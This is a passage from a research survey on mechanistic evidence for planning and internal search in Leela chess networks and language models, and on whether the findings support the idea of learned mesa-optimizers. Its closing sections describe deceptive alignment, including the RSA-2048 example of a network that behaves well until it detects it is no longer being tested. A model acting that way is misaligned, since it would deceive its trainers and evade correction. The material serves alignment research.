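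L12H12 was more active in positions that lead to checkmate, while another head, L12H17, was more active in positions that do not. So the network has several partly specialised routes for this information. Cruz says he cannot definitively distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. A network might recognise the knight sacrifice and the rook mate as one familiar pattern and mark both squares, without computing the second move from the first. That would still count as look-ahead, but it might not extend to unfamiliar positions.

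### Whether it compares two lines

To study alternatives, Cruz looked for puzzles in which Leela gave each of two first moves a probability of at least 30 percent, and then gave a high probability to one continuation of each line. Across the two lines, the solver's first and third moves had to land on four different squares, and he excluded puzzles whose solution was checkmate. Of about 4 million puzzles, 609 qualified.

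If A and B are the two lines, patching the first-move square of B raised the odds of A's first move, and vice versa. Patching the third-move square of B often had the same effect. The network therefore represents a later move in each line, and disrupting its representation of one line makes it more likely to choose the other. Cruz concludes that the network considers multiple move sequences.

This doesn't show that the network compares the lines, because the move probabilities must add up to one. Suppose moves A and B have equal scores and all others are negligible, so each has a probability of 50 percent. If B's score falls by 1, A's probability rises to 73 percent, although the network's evaluation of A hasn't changed. The patching results would look the same if the network evaluated each line separately and only the final softmax combined their scores. Cruz's ablations suggest something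 close to this, since L12H12 copied information within each line but not between them. L12H12 did attend across lines in a few handmade positions with two possible checkmates, but the network sometimes chose neither checkmate there.

Lin and colleagues measured the separation directly in BT4. For each of the network's two top-ranked moves, they listed the 100 features that most affected it. The two lists shared 7 percent of their combined features on average, 8.4 percent when the moves were rated closely, and 1.6 percent when one was rated far above the other. In those clear-cut positions, ablating a feature changed later features for the same move by 67 percent on average, but features for the other move by only 1.8 percent. Some separation is expected because the policy head reads each move from its own squares, but the results fit parallel assessment better than competition between lines.

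This could still be called a search over many candidates, with the softmax comparing them, though an image classifier also scores many labels at once and outputs the best, and Hubinger and colleagues did not count that as optimizing. The case for search would be stronger if researchers showed that each move's score depends on how good the position at the end of its line is. In the Sokoban network, rival routes suppress each other well before the output, but nobody has found the equivalent in Leela. A simple test would be to damage line B and measure the odds of A against a third, unrelated move. Those odds should change if the lines interact inside the network, but not if they interact only through the final softmax.

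### Solutions that the network finds and drops

Jenner and colleagues studied only puzzles that the network solves. Sandmann and colleagues asked what happens to look-ahead when the network fails. They switched off all the layers after a chosen one, kept the normalisation steps, and applied the policy head to the result. This is a version of the logit lens, which shows what a network would output if it stopped early. They then ran a tournament between the resulting players.

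| Last active layer | None | 5 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | Full network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elo rating | 351 | 993 | 1082 | 1117 | 1356 | 1670 | 2268 |

Playing strength rises quickly in the early layers, stalls in the middle layers and then climbs steeply from about L12H12's layer. The favourite move often changes between layers, instead of one move slowly gaining probability. In one puzzle, the early layers favoured captures, layer 9 favoured a check, layer 12 favoured a quiet rook move, and only the final output favoured the correct knight sacrifice.

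In other puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues call forgotten puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some middle layer but not at the end. Using nearly the same filters as Jenner and colleagues, they collected 8,648 of these, along with 23,601 puzzles that the network solved. The solution involved a sacrifice in 87 percent of the forgotten puzzles, and in 68 percent the network played a quiet move instead. In 97 percent, the network's value head rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move it played.

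The evidence suggests that the network still looks ahead in these positions. It counts against the alternative explanation that look-ahead breaks down and an earlier layer happens to favour the right move, perhaps because it favours checks in general. Patching the third move's square again had an outsized effect in the middle and late layers, though somewhat smaller than before. A probe found that square in up to 79 percent of the forgotten puzzles, compared with 90 percent of the solved ones. Zeroing the single attention weight in L12H12 again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles.

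The most telling test used forgotten puzzles in which patching had shown look-ahead and the correct move still ranked first one layer before the end. Zeroing that one weight removed the move from first place in 29.9 percent of these puzzles. In those cases, at least, look-ahead was responsible for the solution that the network later dropped. In the rest, other heads may have carried the information, or a simpler preference may have been enough to favour the correct move.

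### What overrides the solution

The change happens late. In 63 percent of the forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still in first place after the last attention layer, which leaves only the final MLP to displace it. Sandmann and colleagues suspected a learned preference for safe play. They measured it with the evaluation terms of Stockfish 8, an older engine whose programmers wrote formulas for such things as king safety and threats. If $c$ is one of these terms and layer $\ell$ gives move $m$ the probability $\pi_\ell(m)$, the layer's preference is the average change in $c$ that its moves would bring about:

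$$\Delta c_\ell = \sum_m \pi_\ell(m)\,\big[c(s_m) - c(s)\big] ,$$

where $s_m$ is the position after the move. Early and middle layers favoured attacking moves, and later layers increasingly favoured protecting the network's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

To test whether this preference caused the failures, the researchers added a vector to the activations at layer 13 that made the network respond less to the opponent's threats. They derived the vector from ordinary positions, not puzzles. Adding it recovered 71.7 percent of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6 to 92.4 percent, with 519 new solutions and 129 new failures. Adding random vectors had a much smaller effect.

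This is good evidence that caution contributes to the failures. But with the same vector, the network also solved 34 percent of the puzzles in the general set that no layer had solved before, and there the vector cannot have been restoring a dropped solution. Puzzles tend to reward sacrifices and forcing moves, so making the network bolder should help with many of them, whatever caused the original failure. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot explain precisely how the network implements the preference. They found forgotten puzzles in several Leela networks but tested the causes in only one.

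They also checked whether the network was playing the moves its training rewarded. When they ran the training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the correct move 93 percent of its visits on average and ranked it first in 99.4 percent of cases. The network would therefore have been rewarded for the solution if these positions had come up in training. The most likely explanation is that caution is usually right in ordinary games, and the network carries it over to rare positions where it is wrong.

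### Predicting behaviour from a known algorithm

Leela does not always play the move its look-ahead supports, though the 2024 results alone might lead a reader to expect that it does. The positions that Sandmann and colleagues collected include roughly one forgotten puzzle for every three that the network solved. The look-ahead mechanism was present in both groups, so finding it in a new position would not have shown which group that position belonged to.

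Patching and ablation measure how much a component changes a move's probability, but whether that change decides which move is played depends on everything else that affects the output. In one forgotten puzzle, zeroing the key weight in L12H12 cut the correct move's probability from 5.8 to 1.0 percent. That is a large effect by the researchers' measure, but the network plays the wrong move either way. To predict the move, one would need to know what the other components contribute and in which positions they outweigh look-ahead. The fourth condition in the 2019 definition, that the result of the search determines the output, is therefore partly a matter of degree, because an internal result can influence every output but decide only some of them.

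Wrong outputs are also poor evidence that a network lacks an ability. In many cases where Leela missed a forced checkmate, a middle layer had found it. With tree search switched back on, the engine solves forgotten puzzles given enough time. But the final layer gives the correct move a low $P$ in the selection rule, so the search takes longer to find it than it would using the preceding layer. Sandmann and colleagues cite similar reports that when a language model's prompt contains false examples, a correct answer is readable in the middle layers but later layers replace it.

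Removing the last layer would be a poor fix, because that layer adds about 600 rating points and helps on the puzzles that the network already solves. The cautious play that misses a forced win in one position presumably avoids an unsound sacrifice in many others.

The balance can also depend on details that seem unrelated to the solution. Lin and colleagues describe a position in which BT4 gave an immediate checkmate by the queen a probability of only 28.8 percent and gave a pawn capture a higher one. When they removed White's pawn on g2, which has no part in the checkmate, the checkmate's probability rose to 91.7 percent. When they left the pawn on the board and ablated the feature that detects it, the probability rose to 90.6 percent. They traced the effect to features concerned with whether White's queen and king were protected. An account of how BT4 finds checkmates would therefore have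 left out a pawn that affected its choice of move.

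## Planning ahead inside language models

Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Lindsey and colleagues traced how the model does this and found that features for "rabbit" were already active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. They had expected the model to compose the line freely and choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word. A language model could write rhyming verse that way, without a plan, because it produces one token per forward pass.

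### A rhyme word that shapes its line

In the feature circuit, the end of the first line activates features for its rhyming sound, and these activate features for two words that rhyme with it, "rabbit" and "habit". The word features are active on the newline token and influence the wording of the second line as well as its ending. For example, the "rabbit" features promote features for comparisons, which help produce the word "like". When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote lines that led up to "habit" instead, such as "His hunger was a powerful habit".

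To find out which token holds this plan, they suppressed both candidates and switched on a feature for "green", taken from another poem, at each token in turn. The last word changed only when they did this at the newline. They also switched on features for "rabbit" and "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70 percent of cases. In the successful examples they print, the rest of the line suits the new ending, though some of the lines no longer rhyme. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the model wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

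Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied. Either the model does not always plan, or their tools miss some planned words. They also studied a single model whose weights are private, so other groups have had to look for the same mechanism in different models.

### Why decoding a future word is not enough

Several earlier studies had trained probes to predict a model's later words from its current activations, and some described successful prediction as planning. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, object that this doesn't show planning. A probe would do well on a model that always outputs the same token, or on one that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, because their outputs are perfectly predictable, but neither model needs to plan.

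They propose two causal conditions instead. The first, forward planning, requires the model to have an internal representation of a word or concept that causes it to output that word or concept later than the next token. The second, backward planning, requires the same representation to also cause the model to produce earlier words that prepare for it. They call the combination latent planning because the plan never appears in the text, unlike a search that a model writes out.

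The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" shows the reason for requiring both conditions. A model may represent "Austin" as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from saying "Austin" later. That would satisfy the first condition. But the model would have written "is" whatever the capital was, so the representation of "Austin" probably did not influence the choice of that earlier word.

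### How "accountant" produces "an"

Their main test requires a plan that reaches only one word past the next. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is going to say "accountant" has to say "an" first. Hanna and Ameisen traced circuits for such sentences in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion weights. They used transcoders, auxiliary networks that reproduce the output of each MLP from a small number of interpretable features. In the 14B model, a typical circuit works as follows:

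1. At the last word of the prompt, "is", features for accounting and accountants become active.
2. These activate features that promote the word "accountant" or its first letters.
3. Those in turn activate features that promote the word "an".
4. The model outputs "an", and "accountant" can follow.

Performance depended strongly on size. Recall is the share of the sentences requiring a given article for which the model supplied it.

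| Model size | Recall of "a" | Recall of "an" | Planning features on "an" sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | Above 80% | None, since they always chose "a" | Seldom active |
| 4B and 8B | Above 80% | Rising with size | Far fewer active in failures than in successes |
| 14B | Above 80% | Above 80% | Many active in both |

In a second task, the prompt was "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is 1". Models with fewer than 14B parameters could work out the number but produced phrases like "there are 1 dog". They had the information needed to plan ahead but did not use it to choose the verb.

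To test whether the planning features matter, the researchers set them to zero in sentences that a model had completed correctly. This made "an" less likely where it was correct but hardly affected sentences that needed "a", probably because "a" is far more common in English and a model can produce it by default. They then multiplied the same kind of features by five in sentences that a model had got wrong. The probability of "an" rose sharply, even in the 4B and 8B models, while boosting random features did not help.

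A simpler explanation would be that the "accountant" features push the output directly towards "an". The researchers checked this by boosting the planning features while holding all other features fixed, which left only direct effects. Boosting then did harm about as often as it helped, so much of the planning features' usual effect must come through the features that promote "an". Another possibility is that the model treats "an accountant" as one long word, but the researchers found similar circuits for "is 1 dog left", where this is much less plausible.

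This is fairly convincing evidence of backward planning, at the shortest distance that the definition allows.

### Rhymes in the Qwen models

Hanna and Ameisen found much less planning in couplets, which require a longer plan. They gave the models 985 opening lines. The 14B model produced an exact rhyme about 60 percent of the time, or about 80 percent counting rhymes that match only in the vowel.

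Its circuit looks more like late retrieval than like the planning in Claude's. The model shows little sign of a plan when it begins the second line. As the line nears its end, features that mark the approaching line ending become active and direct attention back to the end of the first line. Features for the rhyming sound are then carried over and promote a word that fits.

The researchers next reversed the features for the rhyme sound at the end of the first line and strongly activated those for a different sound. The largest models then used the new rhyme in about 40 percent of couplets, which shows forward planning. If backward planning had also occurred, the new second lines should have led into the new rhyme better than the old ones did. To test this, the researchers removed the last word from both versions of the second line and had the model finish each while still steering it toward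 the new sound. It reached the new rhyme about equally often from both.

Some circuits in the larger models were a partial exception. They contained a feature for a specific word, which was active shortly before the model wrote that word. When the researchers activated these features while a model was continuing children's stories, it sometimes produced a whole phrase that fit the word, such as "in the night" or "had a recurring dream". This happened more in larger models, but such features appeared in only a small minority of couplets, and the result was sensitive to how strongly the researchers activated them.

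### Steering 23 models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, reached a more positive conclusion with a simpler method. They tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion weights. For each pair of rhymes, they averaged a model's activations over 85 first lines with each ending and took the difference. To turn an "-ing" rhyme into an "-ight" rhyme, for example, they added the vector

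$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{h}_{\text{-ight}} - \bar{h}_{\text{-ing}})$$

to the activations at one token near the end of the first line. This is called steering. One couplet had originally ended "Soaring above where true joy will sing". After steering, Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, and in most of them it produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed. To look for backward planning, Maar and colleagues gave the model each finished second line without the first line or the final word, and had it supply a new final word. If the model had written the second line to lead up to its rhyme, it should often return to the same rhyme without seeing the first line. All the models did so more often than chance, and lines written under steering led back to the new rhyme at similar rates. They conclude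 that implicit planning is universal and present in models as small as 1 billion weights.

They also steered models at the end of a question, from an answer such as "eye" towards one such as "heart". The models then used "an" less often and "a" more often, before naming either noun.

Two attention heads carry out part of the mechanism in Gemma2 9B. Patching only these heads recovered 59 to 93 percent of the effect of steering in four couplets. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second, but they affect the next word only at certain points, usually near the end of the second line.

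### Whether the plan moves to the line break

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, the plan was located at the newline. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the newline had much effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. Ma and Rui (2026) examined this difference in *Where's the Plan?*, using probes and activation patching in 14 models, the largest of which was Llama-3.1-70B.

Ma and Rui's probes could predict the coming rhyme from the newline in the largest model of each family. The signal was specific to poetry. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Patching gave very different results. Ma and Rui replaced the activations at one token, in all layers, with those from a poem that had a different rhyme, and counted how often the second line switched to that rhyme.

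| Model | Patch at the last word of line one | Patch at the newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B made substantial use of the activations at the newline. Patching one layer at a time showed that in early layers, the rhyme depended on the activations at the last word of the first line. Around layer 30, that dependence fell, and the rhyme came to depend mainly on the activations at the newline. Five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry most of the information from the last word to the newline. Patching only the path through these heads changed the rhyme in 57 percent of lines, compared with 63 percent for replacing all activations at the newline in the most effective single layer.

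These results come from five pairs of poems with 20 samples each, so the exact rates are uncertain. The difference between Gemma-3-27B and the other models is too large for this uncertainty to matter much. Steering also gave the same pattern in the largest model of each family.

### Attempts to repeat the result in small models

The first version of *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) reported that two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, had the same planning site as Claude. As in Claude, activating a rhyme feature at one position changed the model's choice of rhyme, and activating it at any other position did not. A correction in July 2026 withdrew part of this claim. The position was the last token of the prompt, immediately before the rhyme word, and activating the features at the newline, Claude's planning site, had no effect on the rhyme.

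Steering at the last token is weak evidence of planning because that token feeds directly into the next word. A follow-up, *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026), found that even random features had most of their influence there, though their influence was much smaller. It also ended the prompt earlier, at the newline, so that the models had to write the whole line. In one set of runs on Gemma 2 2B, activating the feature for "around" at the newline made "around" the first word in 703 of 720 lines. A typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out," which kept its old rhyme.

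Jacopin had found these features by looking for ones that promote rhyme words in the output, so they might only mean "say this word now". Lindsey and colleagues had found theirs by tracing an actual completion. To avoid depending on features, Jacopin patched the newline in Gemma 2 2B between poems that were identical except for the last word of the third line. The fourth line switched to the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without patching. The experiment could have detected a true rate of about 1.4 percent.

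Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, had already tested the carrot couplet on an instruction-tuned version of the same small model. The model wrote "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features for "habit" affected the output only at the final step, so by their criteria the model was improvising.

Yet the model did plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort pairs by their second element, which in Python means writing `key=lambda x: x[1]`. A feature promoting the "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces this expression. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket without writing the comma or the "1". On other tasks, and sometimes on neighbouring tokens of the same task, it improvised. A model may therefore plan only where its training rewarded planning often enough.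 Hanna and Ameisen suspect the same, since they found different circuits for articles and couplets.

### Sources of the disagreement

Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between models. Ma and Rui applied one method to every model and found a working plan at the newline in only one of them. Maar and colleagues agree about that model, and Ma and Rui didn't test Gemma2 9B, the other model that could be steered at the newline. Jacopin's results at the newline are also consistent with differences between models, because no other model of that size has shown an effect there.

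Whether steering results show planning depends partly on what counts as a plan. The last word of the first line is part of the input, and changing its activations in an early layer is close to changing the word itself. Any model that rhymes should respond to that, whether or not it plans, so successful steering at this position in 23 models is weak evidence of forward planning. The newline has no sound of its own, so any rhyme information that affects the output from there must come from earlier computation. But a stored sound only restricts which word can end the next line. A representation of "rabbit", a specific word that appears nowhere in the prompt, is much closer to a decision about what to write.

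The tests of backward planning also differ. Hanna and Ameisen kept the new rhyme active while the model finished the line, which may have been enough to produce the rhyme whatever words came before. Maar and colleagues removed the new rhyme, so any effect on the rhyme had to come from the words of the line. Their test is more sensitive, but a line counts as prepared even if the preparation began only a word or two before the end. Topic may also account for some of the effect, since rhyming words such as "light", "night" and "bright" can be related in meaning.

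The two groups differ more in their conclusions than in the mechanisms they describe. In both Qwen-3 14B and Gemma2 9B, attention retrieves the rhyme from the end of the first line and has most of its effect late in the second line. Maar and colleagues call this backward planning because it changes words before the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen want evidence that those words make the rhyme easier to reach.

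A similar difference in strictness may explain the results on articles. Maar and colleagues found a shift from "an" to "a" even in their smallest models, whereas the smallest Qwen models never chose "an" in Hanna and Ameisen's tests. Changing how often a model chooses each article is easier than getting it to choose correctly in most sentences. An averaged steering vector might also directly push the model towards one article, a possibility that Hanna and Ameisen's control was designed to exclude.

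### One target or several candidates

Most of this evidence concerns a single target or rhyming sound that influences the words before it. The accountant circuit shows no sign that the model compared "accountant" with "bookkeeper". The model represented one answer and chose the article to match, which is planning but not search.

Claude's planning of the couplet comes closest to search. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the same time, and suppressing one led the model to use the other. Lindsey and colleagues describe this as considering multiple alternatives. They also report that the sounds in "grab it", including the "ab" in both "rabbit" and "habit", helped activate these features. The feature for a word that matched more of these sounds would presumably become more active, and activation could then serve as a crude score, much as it does for routes in the Sokoban network.

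Nobody has reported that "rabbit" and "habit" suppress each other, as rival routes do in the chess network. As in that network, the final softmax alone could explain why suppressing one option favours the other. The two words might be competing, or both might just be available when the model reaches the end of the line. Measuring whether suppressing "rabbit" strengthens the "habit" features at the newline would help distinguish these explanations.

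In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) looked for rival candidates more systematically, using small transformers trained to find paths through graphs. Each graph contained two correct paths and a decoy that shared no intermediate nodes. For graphs the network had solved, they compressed the activations from before the answer into a short code. They then measured the code's mutual information with each path, which is how much knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

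On short paths, the code shared 7.6 times as much information with the correct path the network did not take as with the decoy. On longer paths, the ratio was 1.45. The networks therefore kept some information about a solution they did not use. This evidence is correlational, because the researchers did not intervene on the unused path. A network that marked every node from which the goal is reachable would give the same result without comparing routes.

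### Larger and newer models

Every model in these experiments is much weaker than the strongest models of late 2026. Claude 3.5 Haiku dates from October 2024, and the open models are mostly small. The failure to find long-range planning in Qwen-3 14B or Gemma 2 2B is therefore weak evidence that current systems lack it.

Larger models seem to plan more, but the trend is uneven. The rise in Qwen's recall of "an" is reliable evidence because measuring it requires no interpretability tools. Comparisons of internal features are less reliable because differences between models may come from the tools. In Jacopin's experiments, the strength of steering varied by more than six orders of magnitude depending on which transcoder supplied the features. Size alone is also not enough, since Llama-3.1-70B did not use the newline, while the much smaller Gemma-3-27B did.

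Maar and colleagues found stronger signs of planning in instruction-tuned models than in their base versions. Nainani and colleagues found that the base version of Gemma-2-2B already planned, but less effectively than the instruction-tuned version. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that pretraining might encourage planning only weakly because the model always sees the correct preceding words. If it wrongly predicts "a", the text still supplies "an" before it has to predict "accountant". Reinforcement learning makes a model continue from its own mistakes, which could encourage more planning. None of these studies tested that idea directly.

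Evidence from newer models is limited so far. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* presents a tool for translating activations into written descriptions. When applied to Claude Opus 4.6 as it completed a couplet, the tool described possible rhymes in advance and a plan to end on "rabbit". This matches the earlier finding, but in a considerably stronger model. By Hanna and Ameisen's standard, however, describing a future word counts only as decoding until someone changes the underlying activation and the rest of the line changes too.

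## How the findings compare with the original definition

The four conditions in the 2019 definition can be checked against a planned rhyme, a pruned Sokoban route and a gradient step in an attention layer, though these have little in common as algorithms. In the table below, "shown" means researchers either read the part from the network's weights or changed it and saw the effect they predicted. "Partly shown" means the evidence covers only some of the networks or only some of what the condition requires. "Not shown" means existing experiments give no convincing sign of it, and "not tested" means nobody has run an experiment that could determine whether it is there.

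| Finding | Several candidates | Explicit objective | Search among them by score | Result determines output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression transformers | Partly shown | Partly shown | Partly shown | Shown in one layer, partly shown in deeper networks |
| Pretrained language models learning from examples | Not shown | Not shown | Not shown | Not tested |
| Path-finding circuits | Partly shown | Partly shown | Not shown | Shown |
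| Sokoban network | Shown | Partly shown | Shown | Shown |
| Chess transformer | Partly shown | Not tested | Not shown | Partly shown |
| Planning in language models | Partly shown | Partly shown | Not shown | Shown |

The last column is the fullest, partly because activation patching tests that condition directly. No entry in the objective column is simply "shown". The regression transformers work with errors, which are needed to descend a squared loss, but they never compute the loss itself. The path-finding networks represent the goal and work out what leads to it, which amounts to a yes-or-no test. A rhyming sound makes some words more active than others, and a Sokoban path is strong if it leads to a target and nothing blocks it. Nobody has looked for an objective in chess, though the late layers' bias toward safe play might be part of one. The only fully explicit objective in this literature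 is the one that designers built into the mesa-layer.

The third column depends most on how strictly one reads "search". The regression transformers get "partly shown" because Hubinger and colleagues count gradient descent as search. If search means comparing several candidates by score, only the Sokoban network qualifies. The path-finding networks might do better on other tasks, since for most of them any correct route was as good as another.

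Some people think these results vindicate the 2019 concept. Others see them as a reason to replace a yes-or-no concept with one of degree, and others think they are evidence about something other than the original worry.

### Vindication

Hubinger and colleagues expected learned optimizers to arise in tasks too varied for ready-made responses, and in networks that can store intermediate results, because stored results give an algorithm more time to finish. Tic-tac-toe doesn't require an optimizer, since simple rules are enough to play it perfectly.

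They also expected a pressure towards compression. A description of the route through one long maze takes a lot of information because it must specify every turn, whereas a general procedure for solving mazes has a fairly short description. A base optimizer that favours short descriptions might therefore find a procedure that solves every maze, even if training used only one maze.

The Sokoban network fits this account well, since it is recurrent and has to solve levels it has never seen. "Risks from Learned Optimization" predicted in 2019 that inducing mesa-optimization in a system of that time would require an artificial, purpose-built setup. Guez and colleagues published their network the same year. They chose a game that demands planning, but trained the network with ordinary reinforcement learning.

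The regression experiments answer the separate question of whether gradient descent could build something as elaborate as an optimizer inside a network. In their first study, von Oswald and colleagues conclude that training to predict correctly is enough for transformers to develop learning algorithms. An attention layer already computes the kind of sum a gradient step requires, so the step takes only one layer and training could find it without luck.

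This is good evidence that the concept describes something real, but it doesn't show how common learned optimizers are, because researchers mostly chose tasks that reward them. Von Oswald and colleagues expected their findings on linear attention to explain only a limited part of in-context learning. When asked on AXRP in 2021 how often trained networks are mesa-optimizers, Hubinger said he had no idea, but guessed that most were not. Later studies don't establish a rate either. They add a few well-examined cases but leave the row for pretrained language models blank, which is an important gap.

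### Refinement

The 2019 definition classifies every system as either an optimizer or not. However, the same paper's argument for expecting optimizers measures optimization in bits, and a network can do any amount of it. *Searching for Search* (NicholasKees and janus, 2022), a forum post about how one might find search in transformers, suggests asking where the bits of optimization in any process come from.

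Choosing one move in a chess position with 32 legal moves takes $\log_2 32 = 5$ bits. If a network uses patterns learned in training to rule out all but two moves, then looks ahead to decide between those two, the patterns supply four bits and the internal search supplies one. In a network that looks ahead along all 32 moves, search supplies all five bits. Both networks might play the same move, and both would count as optimizers under the definition as written.

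Most of the findings look more like the first network. In the Sokoban network, routes compete, but fixed weights favour some directions. The tree-climbing transformer falls back on avoiding dead ends when the goal is too far away. Leela looks a few moves ahead, but the result is sometimes overridden late in the computation by a bias towards cautious moves. The regression transformers run something like a solver, but only for numbers of roughly the same size as those in their training data.

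Hubinger described people in similar terms on AXRP. Comparing every possible action before each movement would take too much computation, so people mostly follow habits and occasionally deliberate and change them. He still counted people as mesa-optimizers, though not as a central example. He guessed that OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at a professional level, was mostly a collection of heuristics with perhaps a little search. Training had selected those heuristics for winning, which made the system look as though it was trying to win.

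If optimization comes in degrees, a yes-or-no detector would not be much use. A better measure would show how many of a network's choices depend on search, and which ones. Researchers took a step towards such a measure in the chess experiment, where they zeroed a single attention weight and counted how often the right move was no longer the network's top choice.

Counting bits also has problems, because the number depends on which options are treated as candidates, and a few bits can matter a great deal. The choice between reporting a mistake and hiding it, for example, is only one bit. A system that searches over that choice and uses heuristics for everything else could be more worrying than one that constantly searches over chess moves.

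### Sidestep

Optimizing most things is harmless. For example, a network that minimizes $(x^2-2)^2$ just finds a square root of 2. Hubinger and colleagues were particularly concerned about optimizers whose objectives and procedures generalize to the real world, because such a system might take extreme actions that nobody intended. They said that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers.

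"Risks from Learned Optimization" describes deceptive alignment as among the most dangerous cases. A deceptively aligned network has its own objective, understands that training will change it if it acts on that objective, and behaves well until it can pursue the objective without being changed. On AXRP, Hubinger illustrated this with an example from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. It uses RSA-2048, a very large product of two primes that nobody could factor at the time. A deceptive network might wait until it saw the factors and conclude that it was no longer being tested, since its trainers could not have computed them.

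That strategy requires an objective that extends beyond the current input, some knowledge of the training process, and a reason to value later outcomes. None of the networks in the table has shown any of these. A path-finding network's goal is a node named in its prompt. The Sokoban network's goal, if it has one, is to get boxes onto targets, and it has no representation of a world outside the level. A rhyme is a target only for the end of a line, and a regression transformer only fits a few numbers.

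On this reading, researchers have found the algorithm the 2019 paper described, but not the danger it warned about, a network that competently pursues the wrong goal. The regression transformers perform worse in new situations, and the Sokoban network still aims for the right targets even when it takes a longer route to them.

Defenders of the concept reasonably reply that if a system had to seek power in the world to count as an optimizer, gradient descent would not count, and the word would be useless. Hubinger and colleagues deliberately separated the question of when training produces optimizers from the question of what objectives those optimizers will have. The studies bear on the first question and hardly address the second. The claims that they vindicate the concept and that they sidestep it conflict less than they seem to, because the first concerns the algorithm and the second concerns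 the content of its objective. Someone who cites a regression transformer as evidence of danger still needs an argument about the objectives that learned optimizers will have.

### Whether an objective over the prompt is a goal

In-context learning is where this disagreement is sharpest, because the objective can be written down. In the sequence-prediction experiments of von Oswald and colleagues, training minimises the expected error of the network's next predictions,

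$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\frac{1}{2}\sum_{t=1}^{T-1} \lVert s_{t+1} - f_t(s_{1:t}, \theta)\rVert^2\Big],$$

where $f_t$ is the network's prediction at time $t$, $T$ is the length of the sequence and the average runs over all the sequences it might see. Inside the network, the proposed mesa-objective is $L_t(\Phi)$, the squared error of a small linear model $\Phi$ on the pairs of neighbouring vectors seen so far. These are different functions. The first adjusts the network's weights to suit every sequence, and the second adjusts a temporary model to suit one. They agree in training because, in those sequences, a model that fits the past well also predicts the next vector well.

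The two objectives can differ, and they did when the networks received regression problems and also paired each target with the next, unrelated input. Von Oswald and colleagues note that a list of $n$ examples yields $n-1$ of these false pairs, so they are almost as common as the true ones.

A small calculation shows what an ideal least-squares program would do with such pairs. Let the rule be to double the input, let the examples be (1, 2) and (2, 4), and let the query be 3. The program sees the sequence 1, 2, 2, 4, 3 and forms the pairs (1, 2), (2, 2), (2, 4) and (4, 3). It looks for the multiplier $w$ with the smallest total squared error, which is

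$$w = \frac{1\times2 + 2\times2 + 2\times4 + 4\times3}{1^2 + 2^2 + 2^2 + 4^2} = \frac{26}{25} = 1.04 .$$

| Multiplier | Squared error on true pairs | Squared error on all pairs | Prediction for 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (the real rule) | 0 | 29 | 6 |
| 1.04 (the program's answer) | 4.61 | 5.96 | 3.12 |

The wrong answer scores much better than the right one on the program's own objective. A more powerful solver would not help, since it would only get closer to 3.12. This has the form of pseudo-alignment, since the system still performs well on its own objective. An in-context objective can therefore diverge from the training objective, at least mildly.

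The objective $L_t(\Phi)$ cannot diverge in the way people feared, though, because every term concerns vectors that have already arrived. Nothing the network outputs can change those vectors, so no output could lower the loss. The optimizer can only adjust $\Phi$. An objective gives a system a reason to influence the world only if some of its terms depend on what the system does next, and this one has no such terms.

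There is also a dispute about whether the network has an objective or only a formula that happens to be a gradient. The attention layer computes a single fixed function, unlike a program that can descend any loss it receives. For one output, the gradient of the squared error on an example is $(w^\top x-y)\,x$, which linear attention can sum directly. The gradient of the absolute error $|w^\top x-y|$ is $\mathrm{sign}(w^\top x-y)\,x$, and linear attention cannot compute the sign. Changing the objective would therefore require a different circuit. Critics say that calling such a circuit an optimizer is uninformative, because one can always invent a function that a given program maximises.

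A circuit that handles only one kind of loss can still be an optimizer, just as gradient descent written by hand for squared error is. The circuit also has a part that could reasonably be called its objective. According to von Oswald and colleagues, the mesa-objective is settled once the first layer has joined inputs to targets, and the later layers then minimize it. Different input-target pairs would give the same circuit a different objective. But the 2019 definition requires an explicitly represented objective, and a fixed squared loss built into the circuit is a weak example of one. The boundary is not sharp, and a network that could switch internally between three losses would fall somewhere in between.

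In-context learning would be more worrying if it involved rewards. On AXRP, Hubinger named RL², a method from OpenAI, as the closest existing case to mesa-optimization. RL² trains a network across many reinforcement-learning environments, and in each one the network has to work out how to get reward. If it does this by estimating the reward of its possible actions and choosing the best, its internal objective concerns a future that its actions affect. It might also have learned to seek whatever usually accompanied reward in training. Hubinger added that nobody knew whether such a network searches, and none of the studies in the table examined one.

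### Whether researchers could recognise a search

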